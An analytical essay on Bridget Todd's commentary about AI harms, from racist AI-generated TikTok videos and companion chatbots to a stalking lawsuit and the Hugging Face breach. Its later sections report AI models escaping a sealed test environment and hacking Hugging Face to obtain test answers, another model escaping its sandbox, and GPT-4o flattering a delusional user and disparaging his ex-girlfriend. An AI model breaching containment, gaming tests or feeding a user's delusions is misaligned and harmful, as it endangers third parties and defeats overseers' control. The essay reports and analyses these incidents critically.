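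In May 2025 Google released Veo 3, which makes short videos with sound from written instructions. Within weeks, clips of invented Black women behaving like racist stereotypes had spread widely on TikTok. Todd covered them in a June episode of There Are No Girls on the Internet, *TikTok Minstrel Shows Are Mocking Black Women Using Digital Blackface*. The episode notes trace the trend to an account called AI Clapback King. They describe the original video as clever and well meant, and link to a talk about Black representation in AI that its creator had posted. Other people copied the format and made it cruder. One series turned a Black woman into Bigfoot, and one of its clips had 2 million views. Another, "Slave Tok", showed enslaved people recording video diaries on a plantation.

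Todd studied minstrel shows in graduate school. In these shows, which were very popular in the nineteenth century, mostly white performers blackened their faces and played Black people as stupid and lazy. In the follow-up roundup, There Are No Girls on the Internet's *Jeff Bezos' tacky wedding; RFK Jr. hawks wearables; Racist AI TikToks* (2025), she argues that the shows also helped sustain a political climate hostile to Black people after slavery, and that the AI-made TikTok videos do the same. The notes for the first episode go further and call the videos "white supremacist propaganda masquerading as entertainment".

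By the roundup, four days after the first episode, Todd had found something worse. An AI-generated enslaved man or woman told viewers that plantation life was hard but that a solar-powered sun hat with built-in fans made it easier, and directed them to a TikTok Shop link to buy one. Todd said people keep hearing that AI will transform the economy, but the actual use was "so small and gross".

The comparison with minstrelsy is apt because people outside the group take on its appearance, exaggerate it for laughs and collect the money. But as Todd noticed, a minstrel audience knew it was watching an actor, while people watching an AI-made clip may not realize the person is fake. After the United States bombed Iran that month, she saw a viral clip of a Black woman soldier celebrating the attack, and most of the commenters she read thought the woman was real. Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a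 business* (2025) describes another clip, in which several Black women scream and pound on a door above the caption "store under attack". Someone who thinks that clip is real has seen false evidence about how Black people behave, as well as a racist joke.

The trend was real. Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors the media, also found openly anti-Black Veo videos on TikTok, including one showing an Atlanta restaurant full of monkeys. Neither Todd's episodes nor the investigations measured how these clips affect viewers' attitudes, so her claim that they sustain hostility is untested, though plausible by analogy with the nineteenth century.

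### Who makes the videos, and for what

In April 2026 Todd interviewed Jeremy Carrasco, a video producer who teaches people to recognize AI footage, for an episode called *The Racist AI TikTok Scam That's Flooding Your Feed*. It is not established which arguments were Todd's and which were Carrasco's. The best evidence on the subject comes from an investigation that the BBC and Riddance, which researches AI-generated media, published in March 2026.

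Digital Humanities Now's *AI Blackface* reports that investigators found more than 100 accounts, run from 34 countries, that posted sexualized videos of Black women who did not exist. The operators don't need to live near the women they imitate or know anything about them. They generate an attractive character, post free clips to gain followers, and send those followers to another site to pay for explicit material. Atlanta Black Star's *Investigation exposes AI scammers hijacking real women's bodies and creating Black caricatures* (2026) reports that about 60 accounts promoted links to such paid sites.

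Some of them also took real women's work. One account took videos of a Malaysian model and replaced her face with an AI-generated Black woman's, keeping her body and movements. Another creator told *Glamour*, in an interview quoted by Black Enterprise, that she at first thought somebody had tagged her in their own version of her video, then realized that an AI-generated, dark-skinned woman was repeating her every move. Sarah Armstrong-Smith, a cybersecurity expert, uses the term "synthetic doppelgänging" for a copy that is close enough to benefit from a person's appeal but artificial enough that its maker may escape a claim for identity theft or copyright infringement. Todd had come across the problem in October 2025, when she covered a DoorDash driver whose account of being harassed at work went viral. According to the notes from There Are No Girls on the Internet, AI-generated fakes were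 drowning out the story. The notes also link to a TikTok creator whom someone had cloned with AI.

Other sellers try to make viewers feel pity. Indicator's *TikTok sympathy scams use racial slurs and insults to sell products* describes an account that opened its videos with a Black man or woman in tears beneath a screenshot of a racist comment. One video then cut to a Black boy crocheting and to a crocheted lamp that the account falsely said he had made. In a May 2026 iHeart episode, Todd discussed an app whose promoters had advertised it with an invented Black woman, presented as its creator. She said that making up the woman's reasons for creating the app was more damning than the AI-generated image.

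The same methods work with other characters. Semafor's *AI fuels a social media marketing scam* (2026) found accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers that posted AI-generated videos of teenagers bullied for selling Christian clothing, alongside links to buy it. "Propaganda" is therefore a doubtful word for much of the material, since many of these sellers probably have no political aim and use whichever character makes a given audience angry, sorry or aroused. But the videos are no less racist because the sellers are indifferent. Angel Nulani, one of the researchers who found the sexualized accounts, said their owners cared only about Black women's "ability to be capitalised as part of the online porn machine". Todd's account is strongest on this point. A seller who needs an instantly recognizable stereotype can take an old one, and this harms Black women whatever the seller believes.

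### What the platforms did

TikTok took down the sun-hat video after enough people complained. After the BBC investigation, TikTok banned about 20 accounts and Meta began looking into the ones on Instagram, according to the OECD's *TikTok and Instagram Ban Accounts for Unlabeled, Exploitative AI-Generated Black Female Avatars* (2026).

Todd used to meet TikTok staff about their moderation policies. She was proud of that work, but in the June 2025 roundup she compared it to whack-a-mole because whenever one bad post came down, another took its place. Her producer Mike Amato explained that posters lose almost nothing if a thousand people each post these videos in bulk and TikTok removes only the few that cause an outcry.

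TikTok disputes that picture. In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism asked it about racist AI videos, many of them about migrants, that were earning money on the platform. TikTok told TBIJ (2025) that it had banned several of the accounts and that it removes 99% of rule-breaking content before any user reports it. That figure can only cover violations TikTok eventually found, so it excludes those that nobody reported and TikTok missed, which are what the investigators were finding. Some would not have been hard to find, since five of the videos TBIJ reviewed appeared to carry Google's Veo watermark. In most cases, though, TBIJ could not tell which tool had made the video. Google said it had clear policies and that its tools would keep getting better at reflecting them.

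### Slop and the "Guaranteed Human" promise

In January 2026 Todd said on *AI Slop Is Killing the Joy of the Internet*, an episode of the podcast Revolution.Social, that AI had put her off short videos altogether. She had loved Vine, the defunct app for six-second videos, but now, she said, "I can't trust that any of these are real cats doing cute things." This harm differs from the insults and theft in the minstrel episodes. She can no longer enjoy even genuine videos, because she has to wonder whether each one is real.

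The episode's description also mentions a gap between Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for AI and "everyone else's horror". The phrase may not be Todd's, and it is too strong. Sora could not have topped Apple's chart if everyone outside the industry had been horrified. Many people seem to enjoy making AI videos but dislike seeing other people's in their feeds. The prediction on Todd's show that opposition to AI slop would grow in 2026 came from Amato, who said more broadly that consumers had had enough of exploitative technology.

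Todd found a hopeful example in her own network, iHeart, which announced a policy called "Guaranteed Human" in late 2025. Under the policy, iHeart would not use AI-generated podcast hosts or play AI musicians on its radio stations. Todd interviewed Will Pearson, who runs iHeart's podcasts and helped make the decision, for an episode released on 7 January 2026. She opened it with a clone of her voice made by her recording software, which she said sounded a little like her and also "weird as hell". In 2023 she had worried about losing control of her voice to such tools. Now she argued that human hosts would become more valuable as the amount of "AI garbage" grew.

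Pearson's evidence was that more than 90% of listeners say they want to hear real people. He said the figure came up in survey after survey, some by iHeart and some by third parties, but he didn't name any. The figure is believable as a measure of what people say when asked, but it doesn't measure how many would notice that a voice they liked was synthetic, or how many would stop listening if they found out.

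Other evidence suggests that quite a few would not. Todd told listeners that nobody is tuning in to hear AI-generated voices, but her June 2025 roundup had covered the Velvet Sundown, an apparently AI-generated band with hundreds of thousands of monthly listeners on Spotify. Pearson also mentioned headlines about AI songs reaching the country and hip-hop charts. Todd's argument that human work will command a premium therefore depends on listeners knowing what they are hearing. A label such as iHeart's could help if they trust the company that applies it.

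iHeart, as the publisher of Todd's show and a seller of advertising, has a commercial interest in that trust. Todd said that nobody at iHeart had asked for the episode, and she made the business case openly, arguing that what is good for creators can also be good for profits. She may well be right. Still, a 90% figure from an executive promoting his company's policy deserves less weight than a published survey with its questions attached. The promise is also narrower than the slogan. It covers the voices and creative work that audiences hear, while iHeart goes on using AI for analytics and scheduling, so it offers nothing to the staff whose jobs those tools could replace.

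## 2026: companion chatbots, women's doubts about AI and the claim that AI is unstoppable

In May 2026 Todd was a guest on the feminist podcast *Undistracted*, in an episode called "Girl, AI Is Not Unstoppable". The episode description contrasts sales pitches and extinction stories with an informed discussion of AI. Producers usually write such descriptions, so the contrast may be theirs. It is unclear whether Todd regards extinction warnings as another kind of advertising, but her objection to calling AI unstoppable is much better documented.

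She had made this argument at length in There Are No Girls on the Internet's *Women Use AI Less Than Men at Work* (2025), an episode with the hosts of *Stuff Mom Never Told You*. (The machine-made transcript does not label the speakers, but Todd presents the research, and the context usually identifies her.) People had told her that ignoring AI now was like refusing to use email. She replied that nobody needs to call a good thing inevitable, and read out a joke from the social network Threads about iced coffee, which no one has to sell as inevitable. In her view, calling AI inevitable leaves little room to criticize how companies introduce it.

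This is a poor test of whether AI is any good, since enthusiasts could have called email inevitable too, and email was useful. It works better as a complaint about who gets to choose. An employer who makes staff use a chatbot has made a decision and could reverse it. In *Robots Gone Wild*, Melero (2026) quotes Todd on the decisions OpenAI makes about a model, such as how capable it is, what goal it gets and how strong the walls around it are. Todd complains that no law imposes a duty of care on those decisions, which she blames on American anxiety about losing the AI race with China. She also rejects the expectation that ordinary Americans will get on board: "I can tell you that we will not."

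The race between countries to develop AI is the hardest part of the claim that AI is unstoppable for Todd to answer. If American users refused AI, its makers would lose money, but a laboratory in another country could keep developing it. Governments have jointly restricted profitable technologies before, as when they phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, so a race doesn't prove that AI is unstoppable. But stopping it would take an agreement between rival countries, and the remedies Todd mentions are mostly domestic.

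### Why women use AI less

Todd's December episode was mainly about people who had not taken up AI. She relied on *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI*, a meta-analysis by Otis, Cranney and colleagues. It pooled the results of 18 studies covering more than 140,000 people and found that women had 22% lower odds of using generative AI than men. Todd said it appeared in the *Harvard Business Review*, but it was a Harvard Business School working paper.

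Todd correctly said that women had 22% lower odds of using AI, but she also said that they were "20 to 25 percent less likely" to use it, as if the two were the same. Odds are the number of users divided by the number of non-users. If half of men use AI, their odds are 1. Women's odds would then be 0.78, which means that about 44% of women use AI and that women are 12% less likely than men to use it.

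The gap has lasted. *A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging* (Ethier, 2026) describes an update with 76 sources from more than 100 countries, in which 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used generative AI. The 22% in the title means that men's rate is 22% higher than women's, which makes women about 18% less likely than men to use AI.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Women may have had less exposure to AI because fewer of them work in technical jobs. AI for Education's *The Gender Gap & GenAI* reports that the gap remains after controls for occupation, age and field of study, and that low familiarity with the tools is its largest driver. Todd was not convinced, saying that AI isn't hard to understand and that men like Elon Musk make it sound hard so that ordinary people won't hold them to account. Her reply doesn't address the finding, because women in these surveys reported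 how familiar they were with AI, not whether they could learn it.

Todd prefers to think that women have weighed the risks and decided against AI. She quotes *There's a Reason Women Aren't Swooning Over AI Like Men Are* (Jagielnicka, 2025), which cites sexual deepfakes and chatbots that advise women to ask for lower salaries than equally qualified men. Todd also describes an argument with ChatGPT, which denied that the economist Larry Summers had ever sat on OpenAI's board, even though he had joined it in 2023. She suspects that ChatGPT was protecting his reputation, though an ordinary error is more likely, and says she has not asked it anything since.

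An experiment in Kenya is the best evidence that access alone doesn't explain the gap. Researchers offered more than 17,000 adults help with getting ChatGPT, and women were still 13.1% less likely to adopt it, according to eWeek's *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds*. But a woman might decline such an offer because AI is unfamiliar to her or because she distrusts it, and the experiment can't show which.

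Todd reports that senior women in technical roles sometimes use AI as much as men do or more, while junior women and women in non-technical jobs lag well behind. If informed caution were the main cause of the gap, we would expect roughly the opposite, with the widest gap among women who know most about AI. The pattern fits unfamiliarity better. It also fits another of Todd's suggestions, that colleagues are quicker to doubt a woman's competence, so she has more to lose if they discover she used AI. A senior engineer has less to fear from this. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training some women and letting others use AI without their colleagues' knowledge.

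Todd also questions whether using AI less is bad for women. For an individual it may not be, especially if she would spend longer checking the answers than doing the work. But Otis, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) warn of harm to women as a group, because if fewer of them use AI, companies will train systems on data that poorly reflect women's needs. Todd's case for refusing AI also weakens as the tools improve. A woman who gave up on a chatbot in 2024 because it made things up should probably try a current one, though better answers wouldn't remove an objection to deepfakes.

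### Companion chatbots

Todd once relied on ChatGPT for much more than work, and she gives her fullest account of this in 404 Media's *Your AI Companion Is NOT Your Friend with Bridget Todd*. Her mother died suddenly in 2024, a death Todd attributes to extreme heat, and Todd moved away from her partner and friends to care for her dying father. She used ChatGPT to understand his doctors, then found herself telling it late at night how exhausted and worried she was.

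By August 2025, Todd was reporting on other people's attachments to chatbots, in an episode about OpenAI's launch of GPT-5. The company had withdrawn GPT-4o, an older and more flattering model, and users who were fond of it protested. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* compared the reaction to a funeral that people in San Francisco had just held for one of Anthropic's models. Todd's opinion of the protests at the time is not established. In December she said healthy people need relationships with friction, and worried about users who "just take and take and take" from a chatbot.

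By the time Todd and Michael Amato released their audiobook, *Love at First Prompt*, in July 2026, she had become more sympathetic to users of companion chatbots, which serve as friends, partners or confidants. She admits she used to think these users were pathetic. One user, Chris, moderates a Reddit forum about AI partners and became notorious for proposing marriage to a ChatGPT character. He told Todd he had expected a safeguard to make it refuse. He is still with his girlfriend, with whom he has a child, and insists the character is only a computer program. Todd found that most of the users she met understood AI's limits better than she did. But users who will discuss this openly with a journalist are probably more clear-headed than average, so her interviews can't show how common delusion is.

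Todd also tried Replika, a companion app, and named her chatbot Hal after the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. She did not fall for Hal, but after enough flattery and increasingly intimate questions she understood how somebody could. She now calls her use of ChatGPT "training wheels" for talking to her friends, some of whom had driven to her parents' home without being asked. She still worries about people without such friends, because a chatbot may never give them the challenge they need if they don't know to ask for it.

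She says the available research suggests that an intimate connection with a chatbot is unlikely to do most healthy adults meaningful harm. Her main complaint is that companies can change a companion's behaviour overnight, as Replika did when it removed erotic role play, and that they collect information about people's emotions that they may later exploit. She expects the next fight over digital rights to be about control of our "inner emotional lives". Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of American adults use AI for social, emotional and personal purposes, and that a third of those consider it a friend.

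She is stricter about therapy and wouldn't advise a loved one in crisis to use AI instead of a human therapist, although she says purpose-built apps show some promise for cognitive behavioural therapy. She mentions that some of these have a designation from the US Food and Drug Administration, but a "breakthrough" designation only speeds up the agency's review and does not mean approval. She accuses technology companies of exploiting the shortage of affordable care. People may also turn to chatbots because they find them easier to talk to. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* reports that 51% of 3,800 Europeans aged 11 to 25 found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 37% with a psychologist and 68% with friends.

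Todd doesn't think people who use companion chatbots want AI to replace other people. She says that, according to academics who study them, these users see a relationship with a chatbot as totally different from one with a human. But in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 39% of those who used AI for social and emotional purposes agreed that it understood them better than most people did. Some of them may come to prefer it to other people, even if they didn't intend to.

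A survey like this can't show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots. In Todd's own case, the isolation came first. Her claim about harm is limited to most healthy adults, so it is no reassurance about teenagers or people who are already unwell.

The sociologist Sherry Turkle raises a concern that Todd's interviews don't answer. She told Hayes (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, that people start to "judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver". Someone could do this while knowing that the chatbot is software, and could become less patient with their friends without losing any of them.

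### Harassment, a stalking lawsuit and a retracted study

Todd's weekly roundup of 8 May 2026, *Jeff Bezos Met Gala; Sarah Paulson Protest Look; OpenAI Stalking Lawsuit*, covered harm to people who had never chosen to use a chatbot. Ally Louks, a literary scholar, received rape and death threats after she posted a photograph of herself with her Cambridge thesis on the politics of smell. (Todd dates this to "last year", but it was November 2024.) An Instagram fan account with more than 3 million followers later published an AI-generated story that advertised a fetish marketplace. The story was about a "doctor of smell" who looked like Louks and sold her own worn leggings to men.

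Louks wrote that Britain had laws against this but that she still couldn't get the posts removed. British law on deepfakes mainly covers intimate images, so it may not cover a clothed likeness in an invented story. Todd read the story as a fantasy of humiliating an educated woman. The advertiser may simply have wanted customers, like many of the sellers behind the AI-generated videos of Black women. Todd cited a UN Women report in which 45% of female journalists said they censor themselves on social media because of abuse. That figure covers online abuse in general, so it doesn't show how much AI has added to it.

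The stalking case is more serious, but so far it is only alleged. According to the lawsuit, as Todd describes it, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur became convinced that he had cured sleep apnoea and that powerful people were watching him. GPT-4o encouraged him and described his former girlfriend, who is suing as Jane Doe, as manipulative and unstable. When he asked whether he seemed unwell, it rated him "level 10" in sanity. (The machine transcript has "insanity", which would reverse the meaning.) He sent fake psychological reports about her to her family and employer. Police arrested him in January on four felony charges, including communicating bomb threats.

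It will be hard to prove that ChatGPT caused his behaviour, because he might have stalked her without it. Doe's claims about what OpenAI knew are easier to check, because internal records should show whether they are true. She says OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for activity related to mass-casualty weapons and shut it down, and that a staff member restored it the next day. She also says the company called her own report "extremely serious and troubling" and then never got back to her.

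Todd connects the suit to an Illinois bill, backed by OpenAI, that she says would shield AI companies from liability even for mass deaths. If the bill covers only disasters on that scale, it would not protect OpenAI from Doe's suit. The suit also shows why good average outcomes aren't enough. If a chatbot with a billion users seriously worsened the delusions of just one in 100,000, it would do so to 10,000 people.

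In the same episode Todd discussed AI in schools. Stanford researchers gave four models 600 school essays and changed only the description of the student. The models praised essays more when the writer was described as Black, and gave more advice on argument and evidence when the writer was described as white. This is good evidence of bias, because the essays were identical. A school could avoid some of it by leaving the student's race out of the prompt.

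Todd also welcomed the retraction of a meta-analysis that had found large benefits from ChatGPT for learning. She said it had appeared in *Nature* and admitted she had never opened it. It was almost certainly Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan's 2025 analysis of 51 studies, published in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, a different journal from the same publisher. The retraction removes a prominent piece of evidence that ChatGPT helps students, but it does not show that ChatGPT harms them.

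### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 Todd commented on an incident much closer to fears about losing control of AI. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to the test. KQED reports that they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), the models stole no customer data, though KQED described this as still unclear.

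Todd told Melero that people should be alarmed, but she blamed the people in charge rather than a "super-scary, malicious sci-fi rogue AI". (The newsletter is dated 26 June, which must be wrong, since OpenAI disclosed the breach in July.) She said the "Terminator" story lets OpenAI talk as if it weren't fully responsible for its technology. This is the clearest statement in her own words of how a frightening story can serve a company. In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, Newport also blames OpenAI's sloppiness and points out that the system was designed to hack.

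She is right about responsibility, but her remark that no law governed OpenAI's decisions is a little too strong. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, though the law sets no security standard for test environments.

The argument for worrying about loss of control never depended on malice, however, and these models pursued their goal by means OpenAI had not intended. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits in that sense. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, says models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless developers train them otherwise, and that competition gives companies little incentive to add safety controls on their own. So OpenAI was careless, and its models also did something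 nobody had told them to do.

### Present harm and loss of control

The breach was both a present harm and a failure of control. It was a harm even if no customer lost any data, because OpenAI exposed another company to a risk it had not agreed to. OpenAI had disclosed another failure of control a day earlier. According to KQED, it announced that it had paused a different unreleased model after the model escaped from its sandbox, an isolated test environment.

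The same remedies would help with both concerns. In *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, Linch proposes outside auditors, mandatory logs for untested models and compulsory incident reports. These would help both a company whose servers are at risk and a researcher who wants to know whether models evade supervision. Linch thinks OpenAI probably felt forced to disclose this breach because Hugging Face had already gone public.

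One can still argue for treating extinction separately, though Todd does not do so in her comments on the breach. Society mostly deals with present harms after they happen, when somebody complains or sues and the company pays or changes its product. The OECD reports that OpenAI and Hugging Face reinforced their safeguards after the breach, but nobody could do the same after a permanent loss of control. To prevent that, developers would have to show in advance that they can control a system, and hold it back if they can't, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

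Counting past incidents can also miss this danger. *…but have the weights left the server?*, an essay on the Hugging Face breach, asks OpenAI to show that its model didn't copy itself to someone else's computer. The essay says such copying isn't very likely. But a hidden copy might do no damage for months, and an investigator who looked only for victims would have no reason to search for it.

Sceptics can reply that this reasoning could justify almost any restriction, including rules that entrench the few companies able to comply. They can add that people discovered both escapes from OpenAI's test environments, though we wouldn't know about any that went undiscovered. According to Melero, OpenAI's models were loose for four days before anyone caught them. If failures stay small enough for people to survive and learn from, good rules for present harms will also deal with much of the larger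 danger. Those rules would be much less useful against a system that learned to evade its overseers before it caused any harm they could see.
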